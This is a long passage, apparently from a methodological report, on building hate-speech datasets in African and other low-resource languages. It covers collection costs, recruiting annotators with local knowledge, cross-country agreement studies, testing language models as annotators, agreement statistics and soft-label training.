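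Published tests on AfriHate have not kept up with new language models. Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro with open models on *AfroBench*, a set of tests for African languages that includes AfriHate and that they later extended. Their cheaper version for testing newly released models has no hate-speech task. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) used that version to test GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0, which performed relatively well in African languages but worse than in English. Those results don't show whether either model can recognise hate in Yorùbá. GPT-4o's lead on that task is a reason to expect that current models would do better still, but this still has to be tested.

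### Collecting posts since free access ended

*Kiswahili Hate speech dataset* (Lisalitsa, 2026) describes a smaller collection than AfriHate, with 6,451 posts and comments, mostly from Kenya, taken from Twitter, Facebook and YouTube. It also explains how to reproduce the collection under current restrictions. Meta has since closed CrowdTangle, the tool that supplied the Facebook posts, so researchers now have to apply for access to the Meta Content Library. YouTube still offers a data service for public comments, and researchers can copy some posts by hand.

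Most of the suggested search terms are topics, such as *maandamano* ("protests") and the name of Kenya's president, William Ruto, rather than slurs. Topic words can find hateful posts that contain no slur, but they also return a lot of ordinary political argument. Of the posts, 601, or 9%, were hateful. At that rate, finding 1,000 hateful posts would take about 32,000 judgements and cost $6,400 at the assumed price, over three times as much as with the Nigerian keyword lists.

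Lisalitsa attributes its small share of hate, 9%, to real-world conditions, but that is still 13 times the highest platform estimate. The instructions also call for filtering tweets by Twitter's language code for Swahili. Muhammad and colleagues found that the service did not support Swahili when they used it, so a team should test the filter on a few dozen tweets before paying for thousands.

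## Choosing annotators who know the language and the place

Annotators have to know the language, dialect and script of the posts they label, and enough about local politics and group relations to recognise an attack. Many people have only some of this knowledge.

### What goes wrong without each kind of knowledge

Bereket Tsegay, an Amharic speaker who moderated TikTok videos in Kenya, often did not know the language of the videos he reviewed. Some were in Luo, Kikuyu or Dinka, according to Chamisa's summary of a March 2026 Christian Science Monitor report. He judged these by the images and the number of complaints, so his decisions would make poor training labels.

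Tsegay worked for the contractor Teleperformance and organises its union, according to Platform.coop's *Bereket A. Tsegay*, so he has a stake in the dispute over moderators' work. But another former TikTok moderator, Gadear Ayed, had already described the same practice in Mozilla Foundation's *Disinformation on TikTok Gaslights Political Tensions Ahead of Kenya's 2022 Elections*. Ayed said moderators commonly got videos in unfamiliar languages, and some videos stayed up because moderators didn't know who the people in them were.

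TikTok says it moderates in 70 languages, including Swahili, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BBC report alleges TikTok is profiting from sexual livestreams involving children*. This is consistent with the two moderators' accounts, because a company can employ Swahili speakers and still send Luo videos to someone who speaks only Amharic.

Even native speakers can have trouble with unfamiliar dialects of their language. CDT (2024), a Center for Democracy & Technology report on Kiswahili, repeats the center's earlier finding that moderators of Maghrebi Arabic handle posts from the whole Arab world and often don't understand the dialect, which makes their decisions inaccurate and inconsistent. Kiswahili also varies between Kenya, Tanzania, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. TikTok relies mainly on Kenyan moderators for Kiswahili, while the website JamiiForums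 uses native moderators from each country, according to KICTANet's *Content Moderation of Kiswahili on Social Media Platforms*. A project whose posts come in two scripts or spellings, such as Urdu in Arabic and Latin letters, also needs annotators who read both easily.

Political knowledge is the hardest to test for, because an annotator can understand every word of a post and still miss a political reference. One meme has the caption "just in time for new year in cologne". It looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know that Cologne recorded about 1,200 criminal complaints on New Year's Eve 2015, nearly half of them for sexual offences, and that a dispute over refugees followed. Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024) showed the meme to people from five countries for *Multi3Hate*, and only the Germans judged it hateful.

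Even local people sometimes disagree about a word. The Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, published comments on a case about the Kenyan word *tugege*. One commenter thought it was still undecided whether the word was a crude insult or an ethnic slur, and stressed Kenya's history of troubled elections. Another, TLJT (2025), argued that Meta should learn the local meaning and look at how each post used the word, instead of relying on its own definition of a slur.

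### People in different countries labelling the same items

Two studies have measured how much hate-speech labels vary with the annotator's country. For *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023), Lee, Jung and colleagues took 980 English posts from an existing, mostly North American dataset and collected another 150 each from Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa. Bui and colleagues took memes from an English-language website, translated the captions with software and had native speakers correct them. Both teams gave annotators the United Nations definition of hate speech and used the majority label in each country.

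| | Lee and colleagues | Bui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,580 posts in English | 300 memes, each in five languages |
| Countries | Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa, United States | China, Germany, India, Mexico, United States |
| Annotators | 1,061 | 445 |
| Labels per item in each country | 5 | At least 5 |
| Items on which all five countries agreed | 56.2% | 44% |
| Average agreement between two countries | 78.8% | 74% |
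| Highest agreement | Australia and Britain, 83.7% | United States and Germany, 78% |
| Lowest agreement | Singapore and South Africa, 74.0% | United States and India, 67% |
| Average agreement between randomly mixed panels | 81% | 79% |

The last row is a baseline for the others. Both teams also drew panels of five at random from all the countries, and these panels disagreed on about a fifth of the items. Separating annotators by country lowered average agreement by only 2 points for the posts and 5 for the memes. The drop was much larger for some pairs of countries, reaching 12 points for the United States and India. Australian and British panels agreed more often than random ones, so a team without enough Australian annotators could probably use some British ones.

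Doing this would be riskier for posts about local matters. Average agreement was 80% on the older, mostly American posts and 76% on the new posts from the other four countries. The drop was larger for hateful posts. When the researchers scored one country's labels against another's, the average F1 for the hateful class was 80 on the older posts and 68 on the new ones.

Judging some of the disputed posts requires local knowledge. A comment with a slur for Aboriginal Australians counted as hateful in Australia, Britain and South Africa, but not in Singapore or the United States. A joke about trees in Harlem counted as hateful everywhere except South Africa, probably because fewer people there know Harlem as a Black neighbourhood.

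However, ambiguity and subjective reactions caused more of the disagreement than missing knowledge did. Two of the researchers examined 400 of the 692 disputed posts and attributed 44% of the disagreement to ambiguity, most often sarcasm, and 38% to subjective reactions, such as annotators' own views on a divisive topic. These percentages are based on the two researchers' judgements, which often differed before they discussed them.

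Bui and colleagues asked seven people with ties to both India and the United States why the two countries' labels differed. Differences in social norms and in sensitivity about minorities accounted for 54% of the reasons they gave. Historical context and stereotypes that exist in only one of the countries accounted for 31%, and language errors for 5%. A written briefing could explain a stereotype or a historical event to annotators, but it is much less likely to change what they find acceptable.

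Average agreement was lowest on memes about transgender people, at 61%, and highest on memes about religion, at 78%. American and Chinese panels agreed on only 42% of the memes about transgender people. Only 3 of the 45 images used to make the memes were on this topic, so the figures for this topic are less certain than the overall ones.

Neither study fully isolates the effect of nationality. Lee and colleagues recruited Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, Singaporeans on Tictag and everyone else on Prolific, so Singapore's unusual labels may partly reflect who uses Tictag. Bui and colleagues used Prolific throughout, but they ran out of eligible people in India and China and began accepting people from those countries who had moved abroad.

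### Members of the targeted group

People from the right country may still misjudge abuse aimed at a group they don't belong to. In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) had 828 people in the United States rate 6,822 English items about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Black people. Three members of the group and three outsiders rated how toxic each item would be to that group. The two sets of raters reached different verdicts on 27.5% of the items.

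If members' ratings are the standard, outsiders usually overestimated harm, most often in content about women, Jewish people and LGBTQ+ people. For content about Asians, however, they more often missed harm that Asian annotators saw. Some of the 27.5% must be ordinary disagreement, since agreement between annotators was fairly low for every group. The original posts were also machine-written, and members might react differently to abuse from real people.

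By contrast, *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) found a mild tendency for annotators to see more hate in posts about their own group than others did, though not in every group. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) cites a 2022 study in which Black annotators were more likely than white ones to rate anti-Black posts as offensive. A team therefore has to ask members of the targeted group rather than assume that outsiders are too strict or too lenient and adjust their labels to match.

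How many annotators should come from the community depends on the task. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* recommends annotators with an insider's perspective when the definition of hate speech leaves room for personal judgement. If strict guidelines settle most cases, outsiders can apply them, but community members should at least help write them, because outsiders won't know which coded insults to include.

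One member cannot represent a whole group. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a paper on reclaimed slurs, warns that comparing insiders with outsiders hides differences among the insiders. Two gay annotators may disagree about whether a stranger can use a reclaimed word, and a panel with only one of them would miss the disagreement.

### Where to find annotators

| Source | Availability | Cost | Quality |
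|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | Quick to find in large languages, often absent in small ones | Usually low, with little training | Depends on screening, and their background is often unknown |
| Trained students | Good near a university where people speak the language | Hourly pay plus training | Fairly consistent, but students are similar in age and education |
| Community organisations | Depends on contacts and trust | Annotators' pay plus the organisation's time | Good knowledge of local insults and targets, but members may share a cause |
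| Subject experts | Scarce | Usually the highest | Best suited to coded or disputed posts |

Crowdwork is the easiest option where it is available. Lee and colleagues paid more than £9 an hour. At an assumed 60 posts an hour, £9 is £0.15 per judgement, roughly the $0.20 used in earlier examples. But they needed three crowdwork sites to cover five English-speaking countries, and the AfriHate team had to train its own annotators because the usual sites had none for its languages.

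Teams can easily lose track of crowdworkers' backgrounds. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, only 32 of 135 datasets reported the annotators' languages, and 18 gave their nationality or similar details. A team using a crowdwork site should ask annotators where they grew up as well as where they live now, as both cross-country studies did.

Training costs more per label in a small project. Suppose three students each need ten hours of training at $12 an hour, for a total of $360. If each student labels 5,000 posts, the training adds 2.4 cents to the price of each label. If each labels only 500, it adds 24 cents, which more than doubles the assumed price. A small project could save money by recruiting people who have already worked on a similar dataset in the language.

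Community organisations can reach people whom websites and universities will not reach. Suvarna and colleagues cite Masakhane, a research community for African languages, and Queer in AI as communities that help build datasets and models. An organisation that campaigns for one group may be less alert to abuse of another, so it makes sense to work with more than one organisation.

Expertise affects the labels too. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* cites a study in which amateurs labelled more text as hate speech than experts did, even though both groups had received training. Most projects can't afford experts for every post, but they can train students or community members to do most of the labelling and pay a linguist or someone who monitors local hate speech to write the guidelines and check difficult posts.

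A team can screen candidate annotators with about 20 local posts. It should ask them to explain each post in their own words and say whom it attacks, since someone who misunderstands a post can still guess the right label.

### The limits of local knowledge

The case for local annotators is that outsiders cannot reliably recognise a local insult, a coded name or a reference to a recent riot. But annotators who understand a post may still be biased against the people it attacks.

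Small teams are especially likely to share a viewpoint. Wang and colleagues note that training and meetings can make a hand-picked panel's labels consistent by imposing a single idea of hate speech. This is useful if the idea is a good one. But if three friends from the same university department all overlook contempt for rural people, they will agree closely on labels that are wrong.

Local annotators can also share a local prejudice. One post in the study by Lee and colleagues called it "sickening" that Malays, a minority in Singapore, have a "holier than thou" attitude. Australian and British panels judged it hateful, but the Singaporean panel did not. The Singaporean panel may have recognised a common complaint that does little harm. Or, since most Singaporeans are ethnically Chinese, the panel may have been used to hearing Malays criticised. Lee and colleagues did not compare the country's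 ethnic groups, so we can't tell from the label alone which explanation is right.

A team can check its annotators for prejudice directly. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) describes an experiment in which Americans rated eight social groups on traits such as friendliness, then labelled posts that mentioned those groups. A team in another country could replace the American groups with local ones and check whether annotators who think badly of a group overlook abuse of it.

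It is better to recruit from both sides of the main local divisions from the start. For Hausa, that would mean northerners and southerners, so that someone on the panel knows each use of *aboki*. The team should record who labelled each post and compare the two sides' labels before combining them. If the labels differ mainly on posts about one group, hiring more people from the larger side will only help that side outvote the other.

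### Whether a language model can replace them

Using a language model costs far less than a panel and avoids the fatigue of reading abuse. In one of the largest tests of models as annotators in a language other than English, *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026) gave 17 models 5,000 comments in Bangla (Bengali). Three graduate students had sorted the comments into six classes, including violence, propaganda and not hateful. The models had to sort them into the same classes without seeing any examples.

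Language models given an identity in the prompt often labelled comments badly. When told to answer as a politician, GPT-4o Mini had an F1 of 42 on a scale of 0 to 100. Changing the identity also changed some labels for the same comments. GPT-3.5 Turbo's labels differed in 31% of cases depending on whether the prompt described it as a journalist. For Qwen 2.5, a much smaller model, switching between "female" and "not female" changed under 1% of labels, but its F1 was in the low 40s for some identities, so its labels were often wrong even when they were consistent.

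The models' explanations also closely resembled the students', even when the models chose the wrong class. The researchers acknowledge that the similarity measures gave almost everything a high score. Even so, a persuasive explanation is not enough reason to accept a label.

Hasan and colleagues rated none of the models "human-like", but their standard was very demanding. To get the top score for classification, a model needed a kappa of at least 0.85 against the students' majority label. In the studies by Lee and Bui, agreement among annotators within each country was only 0.34 to 0.47 on alpha, a similar statistic. Matching a majority is easier than matching an individual, but many people would probably fail this test too. The classes also overlap, since a comment can be both "offensive" and "harmful", and scores improved when the researchers removed some of the classes.

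A model's labels may also reflect another country's standards. In the study by Lee and colleagues, GPT-4 matched 81% of the American labels but only 75% of the Singaporean ones, and naming the country in the prompt did not help. Bui and colleagues tried 50 combinations of model, language and input, and in 42 of them the model's labels were closest to the American ones. Translating the prompt into another country's language made little difference.

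Local examples seem to work better. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Native Memes to Global Moderation*, tested newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, on memes in six languages. The models performed better when the prompt included one example of each class, chosen by native speakers as typical of their culture. Writing the instructions in the local language helped some models, but when the prompt had no examples, it made GPT-4o Mini worse on average, because the model flagged harmless memes that contained slang or aggressive words.

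Most of these models are now old. *Pushback in a Haystack* (October 2026) used the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash to mark phrases in which a chatbot accepted or challenged a user's factual error. Pairs of native speakers reached a kappa of at least 0.80 in each language, and the model's agreement with them was lower but still moderate to high. That task is probably easier than judging hate speech, and we can infer little from it about Hausa or Tigrinya, but it suggests that results from GPT-3.5 are a poor guide to current models.

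A team can test whether a current model labels posts the way local annotators do. Three local annotators label 200 posts, which costs $120 at the assumed price, and the model labels the same posts using the same guidelines. The team then compares the model's agreement with each annotator to the annotators' agreement with one another, overall and for each target group. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) cites research in which models' labels shifted with cues about party, place or persona, so the team should also repeat the test with a few such details changed.

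If the model does as well as the people, it can reasonably label part of the training data, with local annotators checking a sample. Three runs of the model don't count as three independent annotators, because they will share most of their mistakes. People who know the place should still label the test set. Otherwise, a classifier that has learned the model's mistakes will be marked correct when it repeats them.

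## Measuring disagreement and settling the labels

Annotators who know the language and the place still disagree about some posts. A team has to measure how often this happens, find out why, and decide what to do with the conflicting labels. The usual measure is an agreement statistic, which compares how often annotators agree with how often they would agree by chance. Several such statistics exist, and they can give very different scores to the same labels.

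### How the statistics work

Suppose two annotators read the same 1,000 posts. Each marks 20 as hateful, but only 10 of those are the same posts.

| | B: hateful | B: not hateful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: hateful | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| A: not hateful | 10 | 970 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The two annotators agree on 980 of the 1,000 posts, or 98%, mostly because nearly all the posts are harmless. When one marks a post as hateful, the other agrees only half the time.

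Cohen's kappa and free-marginal kappa share one formula:

kappa = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement, here 0.98, and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement therefore scores 1, and chance agreement scores 0. The two statistics differ only in how they define chance agreement.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two annotators. It estimates chance agreement from the share of posts each annotator put in each class. If both marked 2% of posts as hateful at random, they would agree on 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9608 of them. If they actually agreed on 98%, kappa is (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or 0.49. Fleiss' kappa applies much the same idea to larger panels, using class shares from everyone's combined labels.

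Free-marginal kappa assumes that someone labelling by chance would choose every class equally often, so the agreement expected by chance (Pₑ) is 1 divided by the number of classes. With two classes, Pₑ is 0.5, and an observed agreement of 0.98 gives a kappa of (0.98 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.96.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is how often two labels on the same post differ, here 0.02. Dₑ is how often two labels drawn at random from the whole dataset would differ. Of the 2,000 labels in the example, 40 are "hateful", so a random pair differs 3.9% of the time and alpha is 0.49. Alpha works with any number of annotators and with posts that some of them skipped, which is convenient when a large panel divides the work. It can also count "hateful" versus "neutral" as a bigger disagreement than "hateful" versus "offensive".

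Two projects with identical labels could therefore report scores of 0.96 and 0.49 because they used different statistics. Such scores are not comparable, and a rule such as "0.8 is good" is meaningless without a named statistic.

The choice between Fleiss' kappa and free-marginal kappa matters much less when the classes are of similar size. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) had three native speakers label each of 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian or Moroccan Arabic as sexist or not. The majority label was "sexist" for 42% of the comments. Fleiss' kappa was 0.53, and free-marginal kappa for the same labels works out at 0.55.

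When hate is rare, Cohen's kappa or alpha is more informative than free-marginal kappa, because a high score requires annotators to agree on which posts are hateful. A table of counts like the one above is better still, since readers can calculate any of these statistics from it.

### AfriHate's agreement scores

Muhammad and colleagues measured annotator agreement in AfriHate with free-marginal kappa and found values from 0.46 in Somali and Tigrinya to 0.81 in Kinyarwanda and isiZulu. They suggest that searching by hand (in Kinyarwanda and Twi) and screening tweets before full labelling (in Hausa and isiZulu) raised some of the scores.

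The scores fit this explanation, averaging 0.73 in the eight languages with a screening pass and 0.58 in the seven without one. But in seven of those eight languages the same three people labelled everything, while the other languages had between 4 and 11 annotators. Three people who work together for weeks may come to label alike, which could also explain the higher scores.

The mix of classes also affects the scores. In the Twi dataset, 84% of the tweets are abusive. Two people who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree on 72% of tweets and get a free-marginal kappa of 0.58, which is higher than the Somali annotators' score. The last column below gives a rough recalculation in the style of Fleiss' kappa, with chance agreement based on each dataset's class shares.

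| Language | Free-marginal kappa | Largest class | Kappa adjusted for class shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda | 0.81 | Neutral, 49% | 0.80 |
| isiZulu | 0.81 | Neutral, 54% | 0.76 |
| Twi | 0.75 | Abusive, 84% | 0.40 |
| Tigrinya | 0.46 | Hateful, 58% | 0.37 |
| Somali | 0.46 | Neutral, 62% | 0.31 |

The recalculation almost eliminates Twi's lead over Tigrinya, while Kinyarwanda and isiZulu stay well ahead. It assumes three classes and uses each class's share of the gold labels in place of its share of the annotators' labels. Muhammad and colleagues published the individual labels, so anyone can do the exact calculation.

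### Why annotators disagree

A low agreement score doesn't show why annotators disagreed or whether anything went wrong, and each cause of disagreement needs a different remedy. *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on annotator disagreement by Xu and Jurgens (2026), cites a 2023 study by Sandri and colleagues that found four causes: sloppy work, ambiguity, missing information and subjective judgement. Subjective judgement was the main cause for offensive language.

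| Cause | How to detect it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | The annotator gets obvious posts wrong, or labels the same post differently a week later | Retrain or replace the annotator, and relabel the posts |
| Unclear rule | Disputes cluster around one kind of post, and annotators quote the guideline in support of different labels | Rewrite the rule and relabel that kind of post |
| Missing context | Annotators agree once they see the thread, video or date | Show the context to everyone |
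| Different views | Annotators understand the post and the rule, and still disagree | Decide whose view the label should represent, or keep them all |

The reply "Send them all back" is harmless under a post about faulty phones and hateful under one about refugees. Two careful annotators who see only the reply may guess differently, and more training would not help them.

Carelessness is common enough to be worth checking for. Xu and Jurgens cite a 2025 study by Abercrombie and colleagues in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

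Bazaid and Zubiaga ran two checks on their nine Arabic annotators. They hid 450 clear-cut comments among the others, and each annotator labelled 95% to 100% of these correctly. They also repeated 96 comments from earlier batches, and annotators contradicted their own earlier label on about 7% of the repeats on average. Two annotators of the same dialect disagreed with each other on about 23% of comments, so carelessness can explain only part of the disagreement.

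Much of the remaining disagreement probably comes from different thresholds. The strictest Moroccan annotator marked 55% of comments as sexist and the most lenient 33%. These two may have held different views or understood the guideline differently. Clear-cut comments can't show which, because the two would label them the same way in either case.

### The disputed labels in Multilingual HateCheck

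For *Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022), native-speaking experts wrote and labelled short test cases in ten languages, and three other native speakers checked each case using a written guideline. At least two of the three rejected the expert's label in 21.22% of the French cases (789), 11.48% of the Mandarin cases and 0.73% of the Italian cases (27).

The experts reviewed the disputed cases and concluded that the annotators had not applied the guideline in the vast majority of them. Some had confused hate with general abuse, or counted abuse of unprotected groups as hateful. Others had marked obviously hateful slurs as harmless. The researchers therefore kept every case and flagged the disputed ones.

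This explanation is plausible. The experts had written the cases to be clear, so there should be little room for honest disagreement, and the Italian result shows that crowdworkers could apply the definition. However, each language had only one expert, who was in effect judging disagreements with their own work. The only information the crowdwork site supplied about the annotators was that they were native speakers.

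The French figure may also overstate the number of separate problems. Software produced nearly 89% of all the test cases by inserting different groups or slurs into the same sentences. If French speakers read one such sentence differently from the expert, that one disagreement could be counted many times.

To test the explanation, a team could mix the 789 disputed French cases with 789 undisputed ones and give them to three new annotators who had passed a quiz on the guideline. If the new majority agreed with the expert, the first annotators had probably made mistakes. If it rejected the expert's labels again, the problem would lie in the cases or the guideline. At the $0.20 per judgement assumed earlier, the experiment would cost only about $950. A second French expert should also label the disputed cases without seeing anyone else's labels. Before paying for any of this, the team could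 check the published labels to see whether a few sentences account for most of the disputes.

### One rule or many views

How a team should handle real differences of view depends on what it asked the annotators to do. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive annotation, in which annotators apply a written rule whether or not they agree with it, from descriptive annotation, in which they give their own opinion.

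To show the difference, the researchers randomly assigned 60 people to three groups and had each group label the same 200 English tweets.

| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

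Annotators given a short definition of hate speech agreed no more often than annotators asked for their opinions. A team that supplies only a definition may think its annotators are applying a rule when they are giving their own opinions.

Detailed guidelines don't always work this well. Bazaid and Zubiaga described eight types of sexism and five kinds of comment that mention women without being sexist, with examples in each dialect, and still got a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.53. The comments they studied were on videos about topics such as marriage, work and dress, where sexism is often subtle. The English tweets came from Davidson and colleagues' keyword-based collection, so a rule about slurs could decide the label for many of them.

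The main argument for prescriptive annotation is that many users need a classifier that applies one particular rule. A platform, for example, has to enforce its own policy, whatever its annotators think of it. Disagreement between annotators then means somebody misapplied the rule or the rule has a gap, and the team can fix either. Outsiders can also read the rule and object to it.

But somebody has to choose that rule, and may do so without consulting the people whom hate speech targets. No guideline covers every post. Even the 300 pages of guidelines for Facebook moderators that a whistleblower shared in 2021 will leave some posts to judgement.

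Descriptive annotation can show which posts people disagree about, and whether they split by age, gender, religion or country. Its main weakness is that it needs far more annotators than most projects hire. In one study that the 2021 paper cites, 641 people rated 15 posts. It takes about 96 randomly chosen people to estimate, to within 10 percentage points, the share of speakers who find a post hateful. At the assumed price, that costs $19 per post.

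A panel of three is too small to measure reliably what most speakers think. If 30% of speakers would call a post hateful, a random panel of three would label it hateful by majority vote about 22% of the time, and a panel of nine about 10% of the time. Descriptive annotation also makes mistakes hard to spot, because a careless label looks the same as an unusual opinion.

### From several labels to one

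Most projects aim for a single gold label for each post. Of the 135 datasets that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 48 settled disagreements by simple majority vote, 27 by bringing in extra annotators and 8 by holding meetings. Another 9 left out posts on which annotators disagreed.

Majority vote takes little effort and corrects occasional slips. However, it treats a 2–1 split like a unanimous decision and doesn't reveal why the third annotator disagreed. It can also fail to produce a winner, since three annotators choosing among three classes may each pick a different one.

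Wang and colleagues consider meetings more robust and think too few projects use them. In a meeting, one annotator can point out a coded insult that the other two missed, in which case the minority was right. But the most confident person can also end up deciding the label, so annotators should record their labels before the discussion, and the team should keep those original labels.

Another option is to weight annotators by reliability. Xu and Jurgens trace this approach to a 1979 method by Dawid and Skene, which estimates each annotator's error rates and the correct labels together. The method suits a crowd in which some people click at random. It is risky when annotators hold different views, because it assumes that every post has one true label. If the only Muslim on a panel often sees hate that the others don't, the method may assign this person a high error rate.

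### Training on the disagreement

A team can also keep every label and train on the spread. Suppose two of three annotators call a post hateful. Under majority vote, the classifier learns that the post is hateful, full stop. With a soft label, it learns that the post is two-thirds hateful. Training makes the following quantity, called cross-entropy, as small as possible:

loss = −[s × log(p) + (1 − s) × log(1 − p)]

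Here *s* is the share of annotators who said "hateful" and *p* is the classifier's estimated probability of that label. When *s* is 2/3, the loss is smallest at *p* = 2/3, so raising *p* above the annotators' share increases the loss. Majority vote would set *s* to 1, and training would then push *p* toward 1.

Soft labels record how many people disagreed but not who they were. Modeling each annotator separately preserves both. In the simplest design, one network takes the post as input and has a separate output for each annotator, trained on that person's labels. This is practical for a panel of three, but for a crowd of thousands, developers usually have the model learn a short numerical profile of each person instead.

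The Learning with Disagreements shared task, a competition in which teams train systems on the same data, tests both methods. The 2025 edition had no hate-speech data. Its only data in languages other than English came from a set of 18,778 short Twitter and Reddit exchanges in nine languages, including Arabic and Hindi. Crowdworkers had labelled each exchange as ironic or not.

In *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) report that most teams predicted the spread of irony labels better than a simple baseline did. The measure was Manhattan distance, which for two classes is twice the gap between the predicted and actual shares of either label. The best system averaged 0.42 and the baseline 0.52, so their predicted shares were off by about 21 and 26 percentage points, respectively.

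Predicting an individual annotator's labels was harder. The winning system was wrong 28.9% of the time, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most common label, and no other team did significantly better than that baseline. The winning team gave a language model examples of each annotator's earlier labels, and adding age, gender and similar details hardly helped. Every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not show whether any system could predict a new annotator's labels.

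Systems did much better on two English datasets in which the same four people had labelled every item and explained their labels in writing. The best systems used those explanations, which a hate-speech classifier would not have for a new post.

The previous edition included hate speech, misogyny and some Arabic data, but its organisers wrote in *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023) that the usefulness of modelling individual annotators needed further thought.

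### Evidence from Arabic

Bazaid and Zubiaga studied sexism, which is closer to hate speech because it overlaps with hate against women. They fine-tuned two Arabic language models on majority labels, soft labels and individual annotators' labels. They also tested GPT-5.6 Terra, a 2026 OpenAI model, with one prompt for each kind of label. The first asked whether the comment was sexist, the second asked how many of three annotators would say so, and the third asked the model to imitate a particular annotator.

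The table shows results averaged over the three dialects. Macro F1, on a scale of 0 to 100, measures agreement with the majority label. A lower distance is better.

| Method | Fine-tuned models, macro F1 | Fine-tuned models, distance | GPT-5.6 Terra, macro F1 | GPT-5.6 Terra, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 75.1 | 0.508 | 78.5 | 0.493 |
| Soft labels | 75.1 | 0.486 | 80.3 | 0.415 |
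| Individual annotators | 75.5 | 0.470 | 79.8 | 0.428 |

Training the fine-tuned models on disagreement neither helped nor hurt macro F1. It brought predictions slightly closer to the annotators' votes on average, but the change was statistically clear in only 5 of 16 comparisons, and in one of those 5 the predictions moved further from the votes.

Soft labels mostly made the models less confident across all comments. Their predictions usually moved closer to the annotators' judgments on disputed comments and further away on unanimous ones. None of the models could reliably identify which comments were disputed, which would have made the loss on unanimous ones acceptable. The best was only slightly better than a simple word-count model. Platforms therefore can't yet rely on a classifier's uncertainty to find disputed posts for human moderators to review.

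GPT-5.6 Terra got its best average results on both measures when the prompt asked for a vote count. The study's four smaller Arabic language models handled that prompt badly, and one answered "3" for almost every comment in a test that combined the dialects.

Disagreement also affects how to read a test score. GPT-5.6 Terra and the fine-tuned models were wrong on 30–45% of disputed comments and 9–23% of unanimous ones. On a comment with a 2–1 split, a randomly chosen annotator disagrees with the majority a third of the time, so many of these "errors" are no worse than a human annotator's. Bazaid and Zubiaga examined 19 errors on derogatory generalisations about women that the majority had labelled not sexist. In 14 of these cases, one annotator had labelled the comment sexist.

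Other errors can't be excused by annotator disagreement. Of the comments that only GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged, 35 gave women religious or moral advice about modesty, and all three annotators had labelled 23 of those 35 as not sexist. A team should therefore report errors separately for unanimous and disputed posts.

### Who benefits from models of individuals

Researchers model individual annotators in the hope of preserving minority views. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 15 algorithms predicted individual people's ratings in 46 English datasets, several of them about hate or abuse. The algorithms did worse for people who often disagreed with others, and having more ratings from a person did not significantly improve their predictions for that person.

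Some of this is unavoidable, because careless annotators also disagree with everyone and no model can predict random clicks. But these models are least accurate for the people they are supposed to represent. Recruiting more annotators from a targeted group is probably a safer way to include its views than having a model imitate the group's only annotator.

### Matching the method to the use

| Use | What to ask annotators | What to train on |
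|---|---|---|
| Enforcing a platform's policy | Whether the post breaks a detailed written rule | One gold label, with disputes settled by someone who knows the policy |
| Tracking how common hate is over time | Whether the post meets a fixed definition | One gold label under an unchanged rule |
| Studying who finds which posts hateful | Their own view, from many people in each group | Every individual label |
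| Ranking posts for human review | Whether the post breaks the rule | Soft labels are worth trying against majority labels |

Prescriptive annotation is usually the practical choice for a small project in a low-resource language, because three annotators are too few to represent a population but can still learn a rule. The team can label 100 posts, discuss every disagreement, revise the guideline, and repeat until the remaining disagreements no longer come from gaps in the guideline.

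An annotation team should store each annotator's label under a code instead of a name, along with the guideline version in use at the time. This takes almost no extra work, and it lets a later team try soft labels or recalculate agreement. If the original team keeps only the majority label, nobody can recover the individual votes.

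## Paying and protecting the people who label

The price assumed so far, $0.20 per judgement, covers the time it takes to read a post and choose a label, but not the harm that months of reading abuse can do to a person. The most serious evidence of harm comes from people who moderated Facebook in Kenya, but their work differed a good deal from labelling tweets for a research project.

### Who the evidence is about

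Research annotators label a fixed set of posts, usually text, over a few weeks or months. Data labellers work for outsourcing firms that prepare training material for AI companies, for example by marking objects in photographs or sorting abusive messages. Platform moderators decide which posts stay up, and their decisions can become training data, as they have at Meta.

The medical evidence from Kenya concerns moderators. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), by the German development agency GIZ, covers data workers more widely. It describes very short contracts, missing written terms, and software that tracks keystrokes and errors in real time. GIZ considers the mental health risks particularly acute for moderators and people who handle sensitive data. Research annotators are the hardest group to draw conclusions about, because most hate-speech datasets come with no information about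 who labelled them, and even finding these people to ask how they are would be difficult.

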